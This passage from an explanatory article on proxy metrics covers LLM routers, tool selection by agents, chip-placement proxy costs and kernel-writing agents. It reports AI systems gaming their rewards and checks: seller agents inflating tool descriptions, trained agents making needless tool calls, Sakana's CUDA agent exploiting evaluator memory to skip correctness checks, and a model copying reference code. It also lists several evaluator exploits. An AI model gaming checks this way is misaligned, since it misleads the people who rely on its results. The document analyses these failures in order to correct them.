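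The same thing happened with real answers. Wang and colleagues paired Opus 5 with a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, and sent one fifth of the queries to Opus. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when Opus answered the second-hardest fifth than when it answered the hardest fifth.

This explains why developers have little reason to make routers send the hardest queries to strong models. The commercial routers must have done worse than random choice because of poor predictions and badly chosen models, since a router that pursued the objective successfully would have done better. Wang and colleagues consider the choice of models the more likely cause.

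### Short answers and "accuracy hacking"

Every correct answer adds the same amount to accuracy, but long answers cost more to generate. A router can therefore raise its accuracy cheaply by sending queries with short answers to the strong model. Wang and colleagues call this *accuracy hacking*.

Suppose the airline has 25 cents to spend on a model that charges $25 per million output tokens. It could buy one 10,000-token answer to a complicated complaint, which would raise the chance of success from 30% to 80%. Or it could buy 100 answers of 100 tokens each to simple questions, raising the chance of success on each from 90% to 95%. Spending the money on the complaint adds 0.5 correct answers on average, while spending it on the simple questions adds five, so the second option scores higher on the objective.

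With the same pair of models, sending the fifth of queries with the shortest answers to Opus gave an accuracy of 59.5%. Sending the hardest fifth instead raised accuracy by only 1.6 points and cost about 67 times as much.

Whether this defeats the designer's intent depends on what the airline values. If all conversations matter equally, improving 100 simple answers is the better use of 25 cents. But if mishandling a complaint loses a customer, while mishandling a simple question only leads to a second message, the objective should give complaints more weight.

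Accuracy hacking also makes routing by topic look better than it is, because the topic often determines the length of the answer. Wang and colleagues found that choosing one model per benchmark beat random choice at the two lowest budgets when they charged each query its actual cost, but not when they charged every answer the model's average cost. Routing by topic can also generalise badly. If the mathematics questions in the training data are hard, a router learns to send even simple sums to the strong model.

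### Proposed corrections

Wang and colleagues propose three changes to how engineers evaluate routers:

- Engineers should score hard and easy queries separately. For queries that at least half the models fail, they measure how often the router chooses the strong model. For the rest, they measure accuracy and cost.
- They should charge each answer the model's average cost, so that a router gains nothing by favouring short answers.
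- They should test predictions of difficulty within each benchmark, so that recognising the benchmark is not enough to score well.

One objection to the separate scores is that using a strong model on a query no model can solve wastes money. Wang and colleagues reply that users would want the more capable model to try, and would ask it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. They call this a design choice and treat the correction as optional.

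The objection is reasonable for the pair of models in their baseline. Opus 5 solved 7.2 percentage points more of the hard queries than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is within the 7.6-point margin of error, and it cost far more. The correction also replaces one proxy with another, because it rewards using the strong model whether or not that helps. If the airline wants a stronger model to recognise unsolvable cases and pass them to staff, it should measure how often the model does so.

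Using average costs removes the incentive for accuracy hacking, but the airline still pays for every token, so it has to check its actual bill separately.

Another proposal measures the router's skill directly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* that a router can score well on cost and accuracy simply because its strong model is good. They instead measure how often the router rates a query that the small model fails as harder than one that the small model solves. Guessing would give 50%. Their own router, which reads the small model's internal activity, reached 68.7% on familiar types of task and 65.5% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 59.5% and 55.2% for the best alternative.

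Wang and colleagues also had trouble predicting difficulty. The correlation between their predictions and the true difficulty was 0.59 when the training data covered all eight categories, but only 0.12 when the data left out the category being tested. Their router still avoided the four patterns, but its accuracy was no better than random choice between the same two models, which were too similar for routing to gain much. Even with perfect knowledge of difficulty, adding more models to the pair would have gained at most one point.

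### How much routing could gain

Researchers often compare a router with an *oracle*, a hypothetical router that knows in hindsight which models answered each query correctly. The oracle usually does much better. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, in which the best method was 10 to 30 points behind the oracle and the top five were within 0.22 points of each other on average.

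Part of that gap is due to luck. If ten models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one is right 94% of the time. The oracle is then scored as correct, even though no real router could identify the right guess.

Lee tried to remove this luck by having 14 models answer the same 294 questions twice. The scores differed in 5.37% of cases, although nothing had changed between the runs. Lee then counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. By this rule, the best single model failed 29 questions that another model solved. A fixed table that assigned one model to each of seven types of task recovered 21 of them. Splitting the table by language recovered two more, which left only six for a router that reads each query.

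Lee also chose a table with cost in mind. Its models solved 262 questions for $3.33, while the best single model solved 245 for $7.69. This suggests the airline could get most of the benefit from a simple table, with one model for refunds and another for rebookings. But Lee chose the models and scored the tables on the same questions, with only 42 for each type of task, so the winner's curse probably inflates the gain. The questions for each type also came from a single source, so the table may show which model suits each benchmark rather than each kind of work.

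### Labels that favour the smallest model

Most routers learn from records of which models answered which queries correctly. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (May 2026), Garg and Sagtani examined errors in such records. They ran 51,689 queries through four Gemma 4 models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and a judge model scored all 206,756 answers. According to the judge's scores, 17% of the queries could not be solved by any of the four models.

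They found three sources of error:

- **The judge.** On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the judge gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, but 82.1% of the answers that software could read had the correct letter. On MedQA, a medical exam, the judge was too generous to the two larger models by 5 to 6 points, apparently because it rewarded confident medical prose.
- **Truncation.** The limits on answer length cut off 65% of answers on MMLU and 57% on MedQA, sometimes before the model had stated its choice.
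- **Answer format.** On MMLU, the software could not find an answer letter in 5.4% of the largest model's answers and 12.4% of the smallest model's. Many of these answers were also truncated.

These errors change how much better a large model appears to be than a small one. On MMLU, the largest model beat the smallest by 28.9 points when scored by the answer letters, but by only 15.9 points when scored by the judge. On MedQA, the gap was 40.4 points by the answer letters and 50.7 by the judge. A router trained on the judge's scores would therefore use the large model too little on MMLU and too much on MedQA.

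Garg and Sagtani conclude that evaluation errors make too many queries look unsolvable. Their figures support this on MMLU, where the share of queries that look unsolvable falls from 20.5% to about 17.9% when they use answer letters. On MedQA, however, it rises from 3.0% to about 16.7%. Both corrected figures are the largest model's error rate, so they include questions that a smaller model may have solved. The study is better evidence that the judge is unreliable than of how many queries are truly unsolvable.

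Garg and Sagtani also trained three routers on 12,000 everyday instructions. They labelled each instruction with the cheapest model that got full marks, which was the smallest model for 79.3% of them. All three routers learned to choose that model almost every time, so they were right about 79% of the time. A router trained on random numbers instead of the instructions did just as well. On 3,000 new instructions, one of the three routers chose too small a model 621 times and a larger model than necessary once.

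The training objective caused this by counting both mistakes equally. Using a large model for an easy query wastes a fraction of a cent, while using a small one for a hard query can produce a wrong answer. On MedQA, always choosing the smallest model would give 42.9% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the largest. When Garg and Sagtani gave all four labels equal total weight, the router's agreement with the labels fell to 41.6%, but it picked the largest model for 54.8% of the queries that needed it. Equal weights are only a rough correction. An engineer who knows how serious each mistake is can weight them accordingly, or have the router predict each model's chance of success and apply the rule at the start of this section.

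### Assigning models to the parts of a system

The airline might also split a request between several models, so that one finds the relevant policy, another decides on a refund and a third writes the reply. Each of these parts is called a module. With ten models to choose from for each of six modules, there are a million possible assignments.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe a search for this problem, LLMSelector, in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*. It needs a set of training questions with known answers, and works as follows:

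1. It starts with a random assignment of models to modules.
2. It takes one module and, for each training question, tries every model in it while leaving the other modules unchanged.
3. A language model called the diagnoser sees the question, the correct answer and what each module received and produced. It judges how well the chosen module did its part.
4. For each question, the search keeps the model with the highest module score. It then takes the assignment that is most common across all questions.
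5. It moves to the next module, and stops when a full round changes nothing or the budget runs out.

The module score is

module score = diagnoser's estimate + γ × final result,

where the final result is 1 if the whole system answered correctly and 0 if it did not, and γ sets how much that counts.

The diagnoser can help when the final result doesn't show which module to change. In one test, the first module had to find a task in a long table and the second had to solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the task and Gemini 1.5 Pro always solved it, but no single model answered more than 30% of the questions correctly when used for both steps. A search based only on final answers got stuck with GPT-4o mini in both modules, because replacing either one alone did not improve the final accuracy. The diagnoser identified that Claude had found the right task even when the second module then failed.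 LLMSelector therefore kept Claude and paired it with Gemini after trying 10 of the 25 combinations.

On two datasets that the researchers generated themselves, including this one, LLMSelector beat the best single model by 56 and 70 points. On four public benchmarks, it won by 5 to 9 points. The models tested date from 2024, and today's models may differ less in their strengths.

Chen and colleagues prove that the search finds the best assignment for the training questions, but only under strong assumptions. The ranking of models for one module must not depend on the models in the others, and a better model in one module must never make another module worse. Each question must also have exactly one best assignment, which is not true of any question that several combinations can answer. The researchers acknowledge that the conditions on modules do not always hold, but found the method still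 worked well in their experiments.

The proof also assumes that each module's true performance is known, but in practice the search uses the diagnoser's estimate. If the diagnoser scores long policy summaries higher, the search will choose a model that writes them, even if the next module then misses the one clause that matters. The table test set γ to zero, so the final answer did not directly affect the choice. Engineers can limit this risk by raising γ and testing the chosen assignment as a whole on new questions, as Chen and colleagues did with half of each dataset. SCOPE, the search for the cheapest combination that meets a quality requirement, avoids the problem by scoring only the final output.

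### How names and descriptions sway an agent's choice

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job. Many of them now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. The agent sees each tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it accepts), but not how well the tool works.

Small changes to a tool's description can greatly affect how often a model uses it. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) showed that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool over ten times more often after such edits. According to *Advertising to Agents* (2026), the edits included assertive wording, claims that the tool was well maintained and examples of its use.

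Models choose some tools more often than equivalent ones, even when nobody is trying to influence the choice. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable tools and rotated the order in which the tools appeared. Depending on the model, 25% to 37% of choices would have had to go to a different tool for the split to be even. When no tool stood out, models relied more on the tools' positions in the list. Training a small model further on text about one tool raised that tool's share of choices from 0.6% to 12.8%.

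Studies disagree about which part of a tool's text most affects an agent's choice. Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling descriptions changed choices more than scrambling names, and that scrambling parameter descriptions alone had the least effect. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) found that parameters had the largest effect, followed by descriptions. But Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the parameter descriptions of every tool in a group, which left no tool with an advantage, while Li and colleagues gave competing tools different parameter names or structures. The second test is closer to what an agent meets in practice, since Li and colleagues counted 78 different sets of parameters among 169 email tools with the same name.

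In one comparison, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. When the first tool called it "to" and the second called it "recipient_id", the five models chose the second tool 1% to 10% of the time. When the second tool called it "receiver" instead, they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. Avoiding "recipient_id" may be sensible, because the name suggests an internal number, not an email address. When a request included a second recipient to copy in, and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool. The models therefore use parameters to judge whether a tool fits the request, but this can also lead them to avoid a tool that works equally well.

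These preferences affect any search over tools. When the airline compares its eight tool sets, each score depends on the tools, their descriptions and their order. The model may never use a good refund tool if its description is vague, and the search will then reject the set that contains it. Engineers can check for this by shuffling the order and writing the descriptions of equivalent tools in the same style.

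Blankenstein and colleagues suggest having a small model list the tools that can handle a request and then choosing among them at random. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice makes the split between sellers fairer, but it makes sense for the airline only if the listed tools are equally good.

### Agents that write the descriptions

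Sellers have a reason to exploit these preferences, and they can now have agents write their tool descriptions. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market with ten real tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram. They first ran every tool on every question to find out which tools could answer it. They then gave each tool a seller agent that knew what the tool returned and was told only to get it selected more often. The seller agents rewrote their descriptions 19 times, while buyer agents chose tools from the descriptions alone.

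Five models acted as sellers, and with each one the tool descriptions came to claim more, including data that the tools mostly failed to return. With four of the models, this did little harm to buyers. In those cases, the buyers' success rate never ended more than seven points below its starting level, and it often rose because more detailed descriptions helped them choose.

When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the seller, about half of its claims had no support in the sample output it had seen. Sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded alike. Buyers then chose the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on the Amazon questions, close to the 28% that random choice would achieve, and from 77% to 40% on the Instagram questions.

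This is adversarial Goodhart, because the buyer uses the description as a proxy for quality and the seller gains by improving the description instead of the tool. In a shorter test on Amazon, sellers exaggerated only mildly when their instructions included a one-sentence request to claim only what their tool returned. But the sellers' owners write those instructions and can leave the request out.

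The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because its buyers couldn't see prices, vendor names or usage counts, and never learned from a bad choice. Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could publish a record of what each tool actually returned. The airline can make a smaller record of its own by running each tool on known bookings before letting an agent choose it.

### Tool calls made for the score

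An agent can also call a tool that the task doesn't need because the call improves its score, or at least doesn't lower it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for this kind of reward hacking in research agents trained by reinforcement learning.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) gives an example from chemistry, in which the researchers rewarded a small model for making the correct tool calls and did not penalise extra ones. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the model made 18.33, about half of them repeats. It made 98% of the correct calls, but in 97% of its attempts it reached the call limit without giving an answer.

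The reward had measured only *recall*, the share of the necessary calls that the model made. The researchers replaced it with the F1 score, which also includes *precision*, the share of the model's calls that were necessary:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The first model had a precision of 19.7% and a recall of 98.25%, so its F1 score was only 33%. Models trained on F1 made almost exactly the right number of calls and always finished. Training on F1 requires a list of the correct calls for each question, which the airline would have to write for its own tests.

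Rewarding only the final answer doesn't need such a list, but it doesn't penalise unnecessary tool calls when the answer is right. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a judge model to decide whether each call was necessary, and subtracts a penalty from the reward for those that weren't. For example, a web search for a mathematics problem counts as unnecessary, even if the search terms look sensible. Necessary calls earn no bonus, because a bonus would encourage the model to make more calls.

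The judge's verdict is also a proxy. It is based on the question, the type of tool and the agent's input to the tool. If the verdict is that a capable model could have answered without opening the airline's refund policy, training will make the agent less likely to check the policy. The agent may then answer correctly from memory in every test and keep giving the same answer after the policy changes.

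## Selecting and designing hardware

The airline rents its GPUs, so it can time all four types before choosing one. A company that designs its own chip can't time it until engineers have finished the layout and a factory has made it. A company that buys accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, can time them on today's models but will use them for years on models that nobody has designed yet. For both companies, the search has to rely on a proxy because the real result can't be measured until after the decision.

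### What a placement search arranges

Chip placement means choosing where each part of a circuit goes. The largest parts are *macros*, ready-made blocks such as memories. The rest are mostly *standard cells*, small circuits such as logic gates. The Ariane processor, a common test design, has 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells. A *net* is a set of points that a wire has to connect.

Software usually places the macros first, then the standard cells. Next, it builds the network that distributes the clock signal. Finally, it routes the wires, planning their rough paths in global routing and drawing their exact paths in detailed routing.

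Engineers judge the finished design by its power, performance (here mostly timing) and area. A signal's *slack* is how long before its deadline it arrives, so a late signal has negative slack. If three signals arrive 100, 50 and 20 picoseconds late, the *worst negative slack* is −100 ps and the *total negative slack* is −170 ps.

*See it to Place it* (2026) notes that running all the later design steps can take weeks on a realistic chip. A search that tries thousands of placements therefore uses quicker measures:

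- *Wirelength* is usually estimated by drawing the smallest rectangle around each net's endpoints and adding its width to its height. A net with endpoints at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) counts as 3 + 4 = 7.
- *Density* is how full each region of the chip is.
- *Congestion* is how much of each region's wiring space the nets and macros would take up.

These are sensible choices, since long wires delay signals and use power, and a crowded region may leave no room for wires. *See it to Place it* defends wirelength on such grounds, and adds that final results also depend on choices made in later steps, which makes it harder to judge the placement itself.

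### Google's proxy cost

In 2021, Google researchers published a reinforcement-learning method for placing macros in *Nature*, and later named it AlphaChip. A model places the macros on a grid one at a time. A simpler program then places clusters of standard cells, and the model's reward is the negative of a proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the cost as

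proxy cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion.

The formula averages wirelength over the nets and scales it to the size of the chip. It takes density as the average for the fullest 10% of grid cells, and congestion as the average of the highest 5% of congestion values. It does not include timing or power.

The weights have varied. The *Nature* paper gave 0.01 for both, Google's released code used 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and Google engineers advised Cheng's group to use 0.5 for both. One of the group's Ariane layouts had a wirelength of 0.102, a density of 0.518 and a congestion of 0.973, which gives these costs:

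| γ, λ | Proxy cost | Share due to wirelength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01 | 0.117 | 87% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.848 | 12% |
| 1.0, 0.5 | 1.107 | 9% |

The same formula can therefore be mainly a measure of wirelength or mainly a measure of crowding.

### How well the cost predicts the finished chip

Cheng's group, at the University of California, San Diego, took 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with low proxy costs, in an older 45-nanometre technology, and ran each through a commercial tool to the end of routing. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, reports the group's repeat of the test with 30 layouts in a 7-nanometre technology. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the proxy cost and each final result.

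| Final result | 15 layouts, 45 nm | 30 layouts, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength after routing | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total negative slack | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| Standard-cell area | −0.010 | 0.058 |

With 15 layouts, two unrelated rankings can easily show a correlation as high as 0.38 by chance, so the first test could not establish much. With 30 layouts the figure is about 0.25, so the second test shows that the cost gives some information about wirelength and power, but it shows no clear link with timing. The timing correlation of 0.051 means the layout with the lower cost had the better worst slack in about 53% of pairs.

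Both tests included only layouts with low costs, where correlations tend to be weaker, but a search has to choose among such layouts.

The match can be even worse when different placement methods are compared, as in Cheng and colleagues' results for BlackParrot, a larger processor, at 45 nm. Simulated annealing is an old method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs.

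| Method | Proxy cost | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | −3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | −1,487 ns |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | −356 ns |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | −1,203 ns |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | −868 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | −322 ns |

Simulated annealing produced the layout with the lowest cost and the worst timing, while the human expert's layout had the highest cost and the best timing. This is the most extreme of the group's nine test cases. For the same processor at 7 nm, simulated annealing again produced the layout with the lowest cost, which ranked third of the six on total slack.

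Timing also varies a lot between layouts with nearly the same proxy cost. In nine runs of AlphaChip on Ariane, the proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, while total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 ns. An engineer who routed several of these layouts could pick a much better one than an engineer who relied on the proxy cost.

### The developers' reply

In November 2024, AlphaChip's developers responded to the 2023 study in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They objected that Cheng's group did not run the method as published. The group had skipped pre-training, in which the model practises on other chips, although the *Nature* results relied on 48 hours of it. It had also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. According to the developers, the group stopped training too early on at least four designs and tested on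 45 and 12 nm technology, whereas Google's chips used technology below 7 nm.

Goldie and colleagues point out that the correlations were weak but positive for everything except area, which the method treats as a fixed limit. The test covered one design, which used old technology and probably needed different weights, and it left out every layout with a cost above 0.9. They add that machine learning often succeeds with weakly correlated proxies, such as predicting the next word when training a language model.

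AlphaChip's developers also cite results on real chips. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of its TPU accelerators. In a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in 2020, engineers ranked layouts by their final metrics without knowing which method had produced each one. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied.

In the updated study, Cheng and colleagues addressed several of the objections by using Google's pre-trained model, raising the number of collecting processes to 256, doubling the training iterations and adding 7 nm designs. Human experts still did better than the pre-trained AlphaChip on five of six large test cases. Simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of nine cases, but AlphaChip had better total slack in most of them, which is further evidence that the proxy cost does not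 track timing.

Cheng's group considers every criticism settled, but three points are still open:

- **Computing power.** Both sides cite the same 2022 paper by Google researchers. Goldie and colleagues use it to show that more GPUs give better layouts. Cheng and colleagues reply that 8 GPUs, the most that paper tested, are what it recommends, and that extra collecting processes only save time.
- **Modern chips.** The 7 nm results after routing come from an academic research technology. Google's public 7 nm version of Ariane lacks the timing data needed to complete the design, so the group could compare only proxy cost and wirelength on it.
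- **Google's own results.** The TPU designs are secret, and licences forbid publishing comparisons with the commercial placers. Goldie and colleagues report that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results, while Cheng and colleagues know of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025.

The two sides agree that the correlation is weak but disagree about whether that matters. Cheng's group concludes that optimising this proxy cost is not a sound way to design chips. That conclusion is too strong if engineers check a layout's final metrics before using it, as they did in Google's blind comparison. A weak proxy can supply good candidates for such a check, but the evidence gives little reason for using it to choose the best layout.

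### ChiPBench

The problem extends beyond Google's formula. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) built ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits that includes parts of CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators. They used it to judge six AI placement methods by the final designs, and found the results unsatisfactory. They stress how regular the layout is and how data flows through the circuit, both of which the usual measures overlook.

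*PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports that all six methods tested in ChiPBench gave worse final results than Hier-RTLMP, which is the placer built into the open-source design software OpenROAD and takes the circuit's structure and data flow into account. The correlation between the macros' wirelength and worst negative slack was −0.08, so wirelength was a very poor predictor of timing.

### Predicting later results

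One response is to train a predictor of the later results and let the search optimise its output. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LaMPlace*, do this with a formula based on the distances between macros:

predicted result = Σ aᵢⱼₖ × dᵢⱼᵏ,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between macros i and j, and the sum covers every pair and several powers k. A neural network works out the coefficients a from the circuit's connections. Before placing each macro, the program calculates how much the prediction would change at every free position on the grid. It chooses the best position and moves on to the next macro.

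Geng and colleagues report that this improved worst negative slack by 43.0% and total negative slack by 30.4%. But LaMPlace's worst negative slack was on average 32% worse than Hier-RTLMP's on five ChiPBench circuits, according to figures that Chen and Han take from the same paper. The new proxy is the predictor's output, which can be no better than the results the predictor learned from. Chen and Han write that LaMPlace's main timing data came from an estimate made before clock distribution and routing.

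Researchers used Hier-RTLMP to make 20 placements of each of ten circuits, changing its settings each time. They ranked each circuit's placements by worst negative slack at several stages of the design process, to see how closely each ranking matched the one after detailed routing.

| Measure | Average Spearman correlation with final timing | Hours per placement |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | −0.03 | under 0.01 |
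| Timing before clock distribution | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after clock distribution | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 | 3.7 |

The early timing estimate has the same name and unit as the final result, but it was hardly more useful than wirelength. Papers still report such estimates. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026), for example, evaluates its layouts by slack and power calculated from the placement, before routing. Chen and Han's correlations come from one older technology and one placer, so they may not apply exactly to that work, but they are a reason to check which design stage a reported timing figure comes from.

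PPAPlace therefore learns from timing after global routing, which takes about a twentieth as long as the full process. Its predictor takes the standard cells as well as the macros as input, and Chen and Han trained it on 5,000 placements of ten circuits. Because the predictor is differentiable, it can also calculate which way to move each part to improve the predicted timing. PPAPlace uses these directions alongside wirelength and density while placing the circuit, then uses them again to adjust the finished placement.

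On five circuits left out of training, worst negative slack after detailed routing was 22% better than Hier-RTLMP's, and total negative slack was 51% better. Three of the five are closely related to training circuits. On the other two, both versions of Ariane, the gains were 15% and 38%.

The predictor is still a proxy, and a search can lead to placements where it is unreliable. When Chen and Han adjusted a placement of one processor step by step, its true worst slack improved from 0.82 to 0.76 times Hier-RTLMP's over about 20 steps. After step 22 it got worse, because the placement no longer resembled the training data. The program keeps the step with the best *predicted* timing, which offers little protection if the prediction is wrong. The loss was small here, with a ratio of 0.77 after 50 steps, but a longer or stronger search would need real measurements during the search.

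It is also unclear how well the predictor works on new circuits. Its Kendall correlation with true timing averaged 0.58 on the five test circuits. But when Chen and Han trained it on nine of the ten training circuits and tested it on the tenth, the correlation was only 0.07 to 0.28. Similarity between the test and training circuits cannot explain the whole difference, because the two Ariane circuits scored 0.62 and 0.51.

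### Choosing an accelerator for future work

Buyers use a benchmark as their proxy, a fixed set of workloads that represents everything the accelerator will run. Suppose the airline plans to buy accelerators for four years. Accelerator A handles short conversations twice as fast as the airline's current GPUs, but long ones no faster. Accelerator B is 1.3 times as fast as the current GPUs on short conversations and 1.6 times as fast on long ones. The table shows how long each accelerator needs for work that takes a current GPU an hour.

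| Share of GPU time spent on long conversations | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (today) | 33 min | 45 min |
| 60% (in two years) | 48 min | 41 min |

Option A performs better in a test based on the conversations the airline's assistant handles today. If the assistant later handles long cases with many tool calls, option B would have been the better purchase. More precise timing would not have revealed this, because the error is in the choice of workloads.

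The same problem is more serious in a joint search, which designs a network and an accelerator together. Each candidate is a pair. The search estimates the network's accuracy, simulates its speed and energy use on the proposed chip, and rejects chips that are too large. Suppose two networks are equally accurate and have these latencies on two possible chips:

| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network P | 6 ms | 9 ms |
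| Network Q | 8 ms | 5 ms |

Choosing the network or the chip first can miss the best pair, as with the airline's precision and GPU. An engineer who starts with network P will choose chip 1, although network Q on chip 2 is faster.

But the company can replace the network in a day and will keep the chip for years. If later networks resemble P, chip 2 will take 9 ms where chip 1 would have taken 6. The joint search fitted the hardware to one network, as a proxy for all future ones. Designers can reduce this risk by scoring each chip on several kinds of network and keeping at least one kind out of the search for testing. Joint search also relies on two sets of estimates, so a network and chip can score best together because of an error in either the predicted accuracy or the simulated latency.

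### Rules against recognising the benchmark

Hardware sellers know the tests in published benchmarks in advance, so MLPerf, the main industry benchmark for AI hardware, restricts how companies may prepare for it. Its inference rules forbid systems from detecting that they are running the benchmark and behaving differently. They also forbid software that contains information about the content of the test data, saves answers for reuse, or uses knowledge of the test program to predict when requests will arrive. Companies may store a model's weights in fewer bits, as long as the model still reaches a set accuracy.

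In 2024, SPEC, an organisation that publishes processor benchmarks, ruled that an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one test's code and data to apply an optimisation that would help few other programs. The test, part of the SPEC CPU 2017 suite, converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC marked the affected results as breaking its rules and stopped publishing new results that used the optimisation, but left the old ones in its database for reference.

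The suite's integer score is the geometric mean of ten tests, so doubling the speed of one multiplies the overall score by 2^(1/10), an increase of about 7%. A difference of that size could easily lead a buyer comparing two processors to choose the wrong one.

SPEC's rules allow compilers to improve benchmark results if the same changes also help a wider class of programs. This is reasonable, since a compiler that speeds up XML processing in general is useful to customers. But a seller can obey all these rules and still spend months tuning its software for the published models. The seller will not have done the same for the airline's own model, so the airline should rent each accelerator for a few days and time that model before buying.

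## Agents that rewrite code for speed

Once the airline has its GPUs, it can still make the assistant faster by improving the kernels that run on them. Few engineers can write fast kernels, so researchers and companies increasingly use language-model agents to write them.

The agent starts from working code, usually written in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. It writes a kernel that should produce the same outputs in less time. The evaluator runs both versions on test inputs, checks that the outputs match apart from small rounding differences, and times them:

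speedup = time of the original / time of the new kernel.

The search keeps the fastest kernel that passes the check, and the agent tries to improve on it. A speedup of 2 means that a kernel takes half as long as the baseline, while 0.5 means that it takes twice as long. Much of the research uses KernelBench, which has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole networks.

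The airline wants kernels that are correct for every input its assistant will receive and faster than the software it would otherwise run. The evaluator tests only a few inputs and compares speed with only one version of the original, so a kernel can score well without meeting either requirement.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an agent that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that the agent matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks. They announced speedups of up to 381x and 147x for two operations.

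Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. By 24 February, Sakana had acknowledged in a statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the statement.

In September, the company published a revised account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A new version of the agent achieved an average speedup of 3.13× on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49× when tasks with exploitable flaws were left out.

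These figures do not directly correct the ones from February, because the new run used newer models and reported an average instead of a median. The filter also removed 88 of the 200 tasks, most of them because a language model judged the original PyTorch code to be wasteful. Some of the speedups on those tasks could have been useful, since real code is often wasteful too.

One excluded task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch version did not take advantage of the zeros, so a kernel that only scaled each row was 51 times faster. Another task includes a step that turns any single number into 1, so its output does not depend on its input. The agent's kernel wrote the known result and was 124 times faster. Both kernels are mathematically valid, but their speedups reflect badly written tasks more than skill at writing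 fast code.

### What the failures exploit

Kernels can score well without a useful speedup by exploiting different parts of the evaluator:

- **Narrow test inputs.** If every test input is positive or has the same size, a kernel can skip work that other inputs would need.
- **A weak baseline.** The speedup is a ratio, so a slow original raises it as much as a fast new kernel does.
- **The timer.** The GPU works separately from the program that gives it tasks. A timer that does not wait for all of them can stop before the calculation has finished.
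- **Stored results.** A kernel that does nothing can pass if the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the correct answer. Sakana's memory exploit probably worked this way.
- **Calls to the original code.** The agent can submit a program that calls PyTorch or an NVIDIA library instead of a new kernel.

*KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes programs that contain a new kernel but never run it. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model on 180 KernelBench tasks by reinforcement learning and found that the model could game the evaluation by copying the original code. The researchers added fixed rules that reject such answers.

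Calling a library can fit the designer's intent. If the airline only wants a faster assistant, it should welcome a program that switches to a better NVIDIA library. But the speedup then comes from an existing library, so it is a poor measure of how well the agent writes kernels.

Timings can also be misleading without an exploit. Lange and colleagues note that the CPU can take longer to launch a small kernel than the kernel takes to run. The search may then reward changes that have little to do with the calculation.

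### The ReLU kernel and KernelBench-Verified

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven models on KernelBench with stricter checks. Each model wrote five kernels per task without feedback, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one.

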